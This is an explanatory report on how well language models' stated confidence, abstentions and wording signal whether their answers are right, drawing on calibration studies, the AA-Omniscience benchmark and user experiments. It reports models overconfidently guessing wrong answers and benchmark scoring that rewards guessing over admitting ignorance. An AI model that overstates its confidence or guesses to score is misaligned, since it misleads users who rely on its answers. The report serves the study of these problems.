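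Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing anything else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, while the actual probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92%.

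Psychologists call this the *hard–easy effect*, and it occurs in people too. It follows whenever confidence responds to difficulty but not strongly enough. If average confidence is $c = a + bA$, where $A$ is accuracy and $b$ is less than 1, then

$$c - A = a - (1-b)A,$$

so overconfidence shrinks as accuracy rises and eventually becomes negative. A line through the two LifeEval results has $a \approx 0.29$ and $b \approx 0.56$. Confidence rises by only 56 points for every 100 points of accuracy, and the models go from overconfident to underconfident at an accuracy of about 66%. The same model can therefore look overconfident in one study and cautious in another. Fable 5 was 8 points underconfident on the chart quiz and about 8 points overconfident on the documents.

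In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions, after discarding those that leading models could answer. The first models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors above 80 points. Those figures exaggerate how miscalibrated the models were in ordinary use, because selecting questions that models get wrong is bound to produce a large error if the models usually state high confidence. Even so, the models were very bad at recognising that the questions were too hard for them. By contrast, GPT-6.1 Sol stated 14% confidence on average on the authorship task and was right 11% of the time. The two tasks are too different to measure progress, but the newer result shows that a model can now state low confidence on a task it nearly always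 fails.

Sánchez's questions were harder when the models had to search through irrelevant documents, and their confidence again changed too little. Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy fell by 13 points and its average confidence by 7. Muse Spark 1.2's accuracy fell by 9 points and its average confidence by only 1, although the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

Models came closer to the right adjustment when they predicted their own success at practical tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave models descriptions of command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing code, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success before starting. They then let it try each task up to 32 times to measure its actual success rate. The tasks came from two sets, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

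| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% | about 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% | about 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% | about 63% | 22% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B lowered its prediction by about 17 points when its success rate fell by 20, and the other two models also lowered their predictions by most of the drop in their success rates. But all three were overconfident on both sets. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on TBLite and 15 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

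Within each set, the predictions were a poor guide to individual tasks. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models would have done better by stating their own average success rate every time, which would have scored 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. On one task that involved setting up a network connection with a login, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

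### Are the more capable models better calibrated?

More capable models are usually less overconfident, but partly because higher accuracy narrows the gap between predicted and actual success. On TBLite, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its predicted success rate was only 6 points higher, so its predictions were better calibrated mainly because it did the tasks better. Tmax-9B is a clearer example because its developers made it by training Qwen3.5-9B further on tasks of this kind. The training raised the success rate on TBLite by 13 points and lowered the predicted rate by about 3, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement in calibration came from doing the tasks better.

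LifeEval avoids this problem because 10 of its 11 models were about equally accurate, scoring between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have earned. Yet average stated confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024. The five models marketed for reasoning averaged 54% confidence and the six ordinary chat models 67%. For individual questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Since accuracy was almost the same, the reasoning models were better at judging their chances. They were also generally newer and stronger at other things, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning, newer training or general ability made the difference. Michael and colleagues also discarded 54 responses in which a model said something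 like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

The portrait study also suggests that the best models have improved. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had the best Brier scores of the 19 models, 0.073 and 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model and 0.437 for Llama 4 Maverick. Higher accuracy alone would lower these scores, but the wider gap between confidence on right and wrong answers is a separate improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna had the widest gap, so this improvement isn't limited to the most expensive models.

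On the documents, however, Qwen3.8-Max's confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did so worst, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was the more accurate of the two. In the authorship test, Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model and had the most informative confidence, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each had an average confidence closer to their accuracy. A model can therefore rank differently on capability, average calibration and discrimination.

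Stated confidence is now most useful to users as a warning that an answer from certain models may be wrong. A low-confidence answer from Qwen3.8-Max about a set of documents is probably wrong, and a low-confidence author attribution from Fable 5.2 almost always is. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence came close to its average accuracy on charts and portraits, but gave little warning of its errors on the documents. Confidence is still a bad way to choose between models. Evidence on the newest models is also limited, since the figures for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 come only from authorship tests and none of the five studies measured GPT-6.2 Astra's stated confidence.

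## How often models guess instead of declining to answer

Chatbot users rarely see a confidence figure, but anyone can understand "I don't know". Declining to answer is the plainest sign of uncertainty a model can give, because the user doesn't have to ask for a number or work out how accurate a particular model is when it reports 90% confidence. However, it doesn't help the user find errors in the answers the model does give.

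Models differ enormously in how readily they decline. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience.

### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out ambiguous or easy ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as 24.8 for the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton.

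Models answer from memory, without web access. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A separate model then sorts each response into one of four categories. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

Models may well guess more in everyday conversation than under these conditions, because few people tell a chatbot to answer only when confident. But everyday questions are usually easier, and many chatbots can search the web, both of which could reduce guessing.

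If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, the three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is positive when a model gives more right answers than wrong ones. A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions.

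The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out earlier ones that had become too easy. Some of the questions are public, so developers could train their models on them, but there is little sign that this has distorted the results. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), 86 models' net scores on the public questions differed from their net scores on the private ones by an average of only 0.2 points.

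### What the hallucination rate measures

The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The calculation excludes correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of the model's answers that are false, which is what the name suggests.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on v1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference means it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 22% as a share of the 32% it didn't get right, or about 69%, although the published figures are rounded, so the rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

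Suppose the rate is 70%, and ignore partially correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model gets 68 right and 32 × 0.70 = 22.4 wrong, and declines the other 9.6. It has given 90.4 answers, so its error rate is 22.4 / 90.4, or about 25%. A hallucination rate of 70% therefore means, for this model, that about one answer in four is wrong. In general, with accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $h$,

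$$\text{error rate} = \frac{h(1-A)}{A + h(1-A)}.$$

On 100 questions, a hypothetical model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would get 50 right and 2 wrong, so under 4% of its answers would be wrong. With 10% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, it would get 10 right and 3.6 wrong, so about 26% of its answers would be wrong, slightly more than for Fable 5.1.

Real models show the same effect. The accuracy and hallucination rates below come from the original question set. The figures for the four older models are from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Artificial Analysis (2026) published the figures for Fable 5.1 in September. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, again ignoring partial answers.

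| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 26% |

Of the five models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, has by far the lowest hallucination rate but the highest error rate, so a user who chose by hallucination rate would pick the model whose answers were most often wrong. The error rates leave out partially correct answers, but this makes little difference. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, which implies that about 2.4% of its responses were partially correct. Counting these as answers lowers its error rate by less than one percentage point.

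The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 gets 68 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, and then learns the right answers to those 10. Its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 24% to 22%, but its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 100%, because the questions it doesn't get right are now all wrong answers, with none declined. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the overall score the company uses to rank models. With those weights, learning the 10 answers would lower the model's overall score by about half a point.

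### Capability and willingness to guess

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. The accuracy ranking is quite different, with Fable 5.1 first and Claude Opus 5.5 close behind. Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that, out of 100 questions, it gets about 59 right and 4 or 5 wrong, and declines most of the rest. About 7% of its answers are wrong, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1, which gets nine more questions right. Argon's accuracy can't be much above 49%, or its net score would put it in the top three. If its accuracy is near 49%, about 4% of its answers are wrong.

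Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B and G9v3-3B have the lowest rates on the original questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings, at 1% and 12%. A model with one billion parameters can hardly know many facts chosen to challenge the best models, so with a rate of 1%, MiniCPM5-1B must have declined to answer nearly every question. It declines instead of guessing when it doesn't know the answer, but it is of little use as a source of facts.

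Declining to answer might be easy for a weak model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply say so, whereas one with a little has to judge whether it is enough to answer. Greater knowledge brings more of these borderline cases. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that larger models tended to be more accurate but didn't always guess less. Research from 2024 had found that larger models avoided fewer questions.

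The Gemini models show that a model can be capable without guessing often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and accuracy of 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. Those figures imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer than 5% wrongly on the newer question set. Its accuracy is only a few points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, so most of the change comes from declining questions that the older model would have guessed at.

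Anthropic's models moved slightly the other way. On the original questions, Fable 5.1 was 1.8 points more accurate than Fable 5, but its wrong answers also rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. Its hallucination rate was also higher. Neither accuracy nor hallucination rate alone would have shown that the gain and the loss cancelled out.

Users can't judge a model's reliability from how often it declines to answer. Carbon left more than a third of the questions unanswered, and its answers were usually right. Claude 4.5 Haiku left more than half unanswered, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that declines sensibly may still state confidence percentages that are too high. Both Gemini 4 models were overconfident in the authorship test.

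AA-Omniscience also does not measure how well each model chooses which questions to decline. To measure that, a researcher would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right. If it got most of them right, it was declining too often.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Their explanation starts with *pretraining*, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

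Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that declines has none. Kalai and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that declines whenever it is unsure with a copy that always guesses. The copy makes more errors but scores higher. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

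This scoring gives models an incentive to guess, because any chance of being right is better than a certain zero. It is less clear how strongly the incentive affects them. OpenAI acknowledges in its article on the paper that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, and describes them as setting the wrong incentives. Developers can also resist the incentive. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 come from companies that compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet in the current results Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% and Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%.

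Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search fails to settle a question, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

### When answering pays

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Some examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

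If the model's answer has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering beats declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $q(1-t) > (1-q)t$, or $q - qt > t - qt$. The term $qt$ cancels, leaving $q > t$. So a model that wants the highest score should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

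Changing the penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. The table shows the v1.1 results for Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon under four penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

The two models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a right one. Someone collecting leads to check later might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on the answers without checking should prefer Carbon. But the comparison is slightly unfair to both models, because either might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated the penalty.

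AA-Omniscience has the same weakness. Its net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right is above 50%, but the prompt says only to answer if "confident". A model that takes this to mean 90% will decline many questions on which guessing would raise its expected score. Kalai and colleagues make the threshold explicit for this reason. They argue that without it, there is a trade-off between accuracy and errors, and no single model will be best for everyone unless it is always right.

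### The cost of fewer answers

OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it published in 2024. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer.

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, with 2 more right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 more wrong ones. GPT-5-thinking-mini therefore lost very few right answers by declining. The loss is larger on AA-Omniscience, where Carbon gets about 17 fewer questions wrong than Fable 5.1 but also about 9 fewer right. People who get no answer have to look elsewhere, even though the model could sometimes have told them.

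GPT-5-thinking-mini's frequent refusals were not a sign that the answers it did give were reliable. It answered 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, so 54% of its answers were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably make models decline more often. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model detect when it lacks the answer. But o4-mini, also a reasoning model, declined 1% of the time.

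A stated threshold also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had applied a 90% threshold to its stated confidence on Sánchez's document questions, it would still have given 118 of its 123 answers, at least 21 of them wrong. Losing 9 points for each error, it would have scored −92 at best, worse than if it had declined every question.

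## What readers infer from wording, length and fluency

When a model answers without giving a confidence figure, a reader who doesn't know the subject can judge the answer only by its text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. In the first of two experiments, 122 of them read the model's default explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

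One group judged GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A second group judged MMLU answers from PaLM 2, a Google model of the same period. The third group judged a third model's short answers to trivia questions. The paper calls this model GPT-4o, but its methods section identifies it as GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions tried | Accuracy on the questions chosen | AUC, internal confidence | AUC, user confidence | ECE, internal confidence | ECE, user confidence |
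|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence did much better, so very little of their information about which answers were wrong reached readers. People who thought they knew a subject did no better than the rest. With GPT-3.5's answers, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.60, against 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

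The true gap may be a little smaller. People usually give round numbers, so many of their ratings tie, while probabilities computed to several decimal places rarely do. If the researchers used their published formula, which gives ties no credit, ties lowered the human scores more than the models'. For example, if a tenth of the pairs were ties, giving each half credit would raise a score of 0.59 to 0.64.

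The multiple-choice prompt may also have made the explanations sound surer than a normal chat reply, because it included the model's earlier answer and asked only for an explanation of it. The answer was therefore fixed before the explanation began. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary use, because once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation would be text that supports it. They also suggest that training on human preferences contributes, because raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations and models learn to write them. They did not test either idea.

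### Why the three models can't be compared

The experiment can't show whether people are equally bad at spotting the errors of weak and strong models, even though user AUC is almost identical for the three models. The researchers chose a separate set of questions for each model so that its internal confidence ranged roughly evenly from low to high. This gave every participant easy and hard cases, but it also removed much of the difference between the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions it first answered, but on only 63% of the 336 that participants could see. On a set built this way, a perfectly calibrated model would get about half the trivia questions right, however much it knew. The third group also saw a different kind of question from the other two.

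Users' calibration error was clearly lower for GPT-4o mini than for the older models, but this doesn't mean that people recognised a better model. Although participants varied their ratings from answer to answer, constant confidence would have produced differences about as large. Someone who gave every answer 80% confidence would have a calibration error of 0.25 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for PaLM 2 and 0.17 for GPT-4o mini, each within 0.02 of the real figure.

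### Hedging and length

The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the wording and length of the text. The researchers had each model write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, at three lengths each. The long version was a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short version had a median of 24 to 34. The third was a statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared in all nine forms about equally often, whether or not the answer was right.

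With all three models, users were less confident in answers that said "somewhat sure" than in those that said "sure", and least confident in those that said "not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and least confident in bare statements.

The extra text did not help participants find the errors. User AUC was 0.54 for the hundred-word explanations and 0.57 for the bare nine-word statements, and the statistical analysis gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both scores were lower than in the first experiment, probably because the hedges were unrelated to correctness and so added noise to people's ratings. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That fits the results, but participants might have done no better on an unfamiliar physics problem even if they had studied every line.

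The prompt for hedged explanations in this experiment asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so the hedged texts often contained reasons for doubt as well as a change of tone. In one example, about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 gave a short hedged explanation of the correct answer, A, but ended by saying that the correct answer was D. Content like this surely caused some of the fall in user confidence.

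### Matching the wording to internal confidence

If people respond to hedges, a model could help them by hedging when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea with a simple rule. For internal confidence $p$ and two thresholds $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, the model should write

$$\text{"not sure" if } p \le \theta_1, \qquad \text{"somewhat sure" if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2, \qquad \text{"sure" if } p > \theta_2.$$

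They applied the rule to the existing ratings from the second experiment rather than running a new experiment, keeping only ratings from people who had seen the version the rule would have chosen. For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. If the model's internal confidence in an answer was 0.60, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read "not sure".

Among the ratings that remained, user AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and 0.65 for PaLM 2, compared with about 0.6 for the default explanations. Users' calibration error was also 5 to 11 points lower. The AUC gains closed roughly half of the discrimination gap for GPT-4o mini, somewhat more for GPT-3.5 and about a third for PaLM 2.

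These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers picked the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's user AUC was 0.65 and its calibration error was 0.20, still better than with the default explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, which supports the result, the models rewrote their default explanations in a more or less confident tone. This kept more of the original content, and matching the tone to internal confidence gave user AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Wording therefore seems to matter even when the explanation gives no new reasons for doubt.

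Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence helped participants judge its answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They answered after reading the model's answer, and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, the model was right 39% of the time, and both were wrong in the remaining 28%. The model was right on about half of the questions overall, so people tended to overrule it on its weaker answers. But they didn't know what to put instead, so a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

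The rule would help readers compare models only if every model used the same thresholds. The best thresholds for "not sure" were 0.65 for GPT-3.5 and 0.50 for the other two models. If each developer tuned the wording separately, "I am somewhat sure" could mean 60% from one model and 70% from another, and a less accurate model would not necessarily hedge more.

### Length when the conclusion is wrong

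Longer explanations could help readers catch wrong answers, because seeing the reasoning gives them more chances to notice a mistake. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* with 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to questions adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. A typical question asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged.

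They then divided the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The percentages below are estimates from their statistical model.

| Length of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

With short answers, people accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones. They did best with medium-length answers, and even then they missed nearly half of the errors.

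The evidence for the apparent advantage of medium length is weak. The seven wrong answers were split into three length groups of two or three each, and the researchers did not write the same answer at different lengths, so one unusually obvious error could account for the result. The 95% intervals for the rate of accepting a wrong answer are also wide, running from 29% to 64% for medium-length answers and from 58% to 87% for short ones.

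The result is compatible with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence. The median answer in this study had 70 words, so many of its "medium" answers were about as long as PaLM 2's long explanations. The errors were also unusual in that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes its own mistake, the reasoning usually leads smoothly to the wrong conclusion, without a switch for readers to notice.

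Fluency is harder to test than length. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate answers from several models on separate criteria, including correctness, relevance and consistency, over three rounds. The raters often merged these criteria into a general impression that depended on form and fluency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. But the tasks and rating forms changed from round to round, so the study can't establish how much of this was due to fluency. A cleaner test would give readers the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose.

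### Confident wording across languages

How much people rely on a phrase also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the answer. Participants saw a difficult geography question, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose between using the reply and looking the answer up later. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, who each answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language.

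When a reply opened with near-certain wording, people chose to use it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Weaker wording reduced reliance in every language, but people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely soften what they say, so "I think" may sound more like politeness than doubt.

Readers rely more on plain statements such as "The answer is..." than on explicit claims of certainty, according to Rathi and colleagues. They seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This matters because model answers rarely state a level of certainty unless the prompt requests one.

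To find out how often confident wording accompanies a wrong answer, the researchers gave three models about 7,500 MMLU questions, three times in each language. The prompt included ten sample answers, half worded with certainty and half with doubt.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Wrong when strongly worded: English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
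| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

In English, answers that began with something like "I'm confident it is" were wrong about one time in nine from GPT-4o and more than one time in three from either Llama model. Such wording was at least a modestly good sign from GPT-4o, whose overall error rate was 19%, but it was almost uninformative from the Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 41% of all questions and on 38% of those it answered with certainty, and its hedged and confident answers did not differ significantly in accuracy.

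Rathi and colleagues multiply these error rates by the rates at which people relied on strong wording. In English, they estimate that people would accept about 7 wrong answers for every 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, 24 for Llama 3.1 70B and 25 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Japanese, they would accept 12 for GPT-4o and 55 for Llama 3.1 8B. The differences between models within a language come entirely from the error rates, because the calculation assumes that people would rely equally on each model. That assumption is reasonable for readers who see only the wording, but readers who saw the full answers might reject some of the worst ones.

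The calculation is less convincing as evidence that Japanese users run a higher risk overall. It covers only strongly worded answers, and 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese expressed weak certainty. A model that hedges more often also gives fewer strongly worded answers that could mislead users, which the calculation doesn't account for.

GPT-4o's figures for English also come from a minority of its answers, because it followed the examples and included a phrase about its certainty only 29% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the Llama models. The error rate of its strongly worded answers might have been different if it had always used such phrases.

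### Do weaker models write less confidently?

If less accurate models hedged more or wrote less fluently, readers could use style to judge which model to trust. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. A good test would take ordinary, unprompted answers from weak and strong models to the same questions and compare their hedging and fluency with their accuracy. None of the experiments above did this, and most used models from 2024 or earlier.

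The same GPT-4o and Llama results allow a partial comparison but show no consistent pattern. In English, GPT-4o was far less likely than the Llama models to say how sure it was. In French the order was reversed, with rates of 89% for GPT-4o, 69% for Llama 3.1 70B and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages include phrases of certainty as well as doubt, and they measure how well a model copied a format, so they are weak evidence of its normal style.

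Length is no better a guide to accuracy. With no limit on length, the median explanation in Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment was 115 words for GPT-3.5 and 64 for PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 was more accurate than PaLM 2 on MMLU, so a reader who trusted longer answers would have preferred the better model. GPT-4o mini wrote 95 words on a different kind of question. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between length and accuracy, and anyone can change the length of an answer with one line in the prompt.

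Leading models seem to be converging in style. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) found similar assistant personalities in frontier models from companies that train them differently. They interpret this as a sign that developers tacitly agree on how an assistant should behave. The finding concerns frontier models, so it doesn't show that a small, error-prone model sounds the same. But if a model's manner comes largely from deliberate training, a developer can make a weak model sound as assured as a strong one without making it more accurate.

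Krishna and colleagues recall that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that it was colder and more mechanical. But warmth is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. A model's readiness to admit ignorance can also stay the same while its accuracy improves, as happened between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder.

A newer benchmark could help fill the gap. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes AA-PersonalityBench, which assesses how models communicate. It combines 30 judged personality traits into eight indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of communication. It doesn't assess correctness, so researchers would have to compare its scores with accuracy on another test, such as AA-Omniscience. A model might also write differently when it is wrong, so they would need to compare the style of its right and wrong answers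 to the same set of questions.

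## Whether people spot wrong answers from larger models

Readers who can't tell much from an answer's wording can still check its content, for example by adding up the figures or running the code. Checking could become harder as models improve if the remaining mistakes are the ones people tend to miss. Of two relevant studies from 2024, one followed three families of models as they grew larger, and the other compared models before and after training on human approval.

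### Three families of models

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were OpenAI GPT models, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten were Meta's LLaMA models, and twelve were BigScience's BLOOM models. Some were "raw" models, which had only learned to continue text. Developers had trained the rest further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. All of these models are now old, so the results are best treated as historical.

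| Domain | Task | Questions | Sign of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within some distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
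| Transforms | Reformat or rework a given text | 730 | Length and amount of change |

The researchers asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. They also surveyed people about how hard the questions looked, and used the results to rate questions from all five domains on one scale, the percentage of people expected to answer incorrectly. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 on this scale, "ngiotuq" 50 and "elmtweoascnednkg" 97.

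*Difficulty concordance* is how closely a model's errors follow human expectations. It is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it, because a user then has to learn only one cut-off. *Prudence* is the share of responses that are not wrong, whether correct or avoidant. *Prompting stability* is how consistently a model succeeds or fails on a question when the wording changes from $p$ to $p'$:

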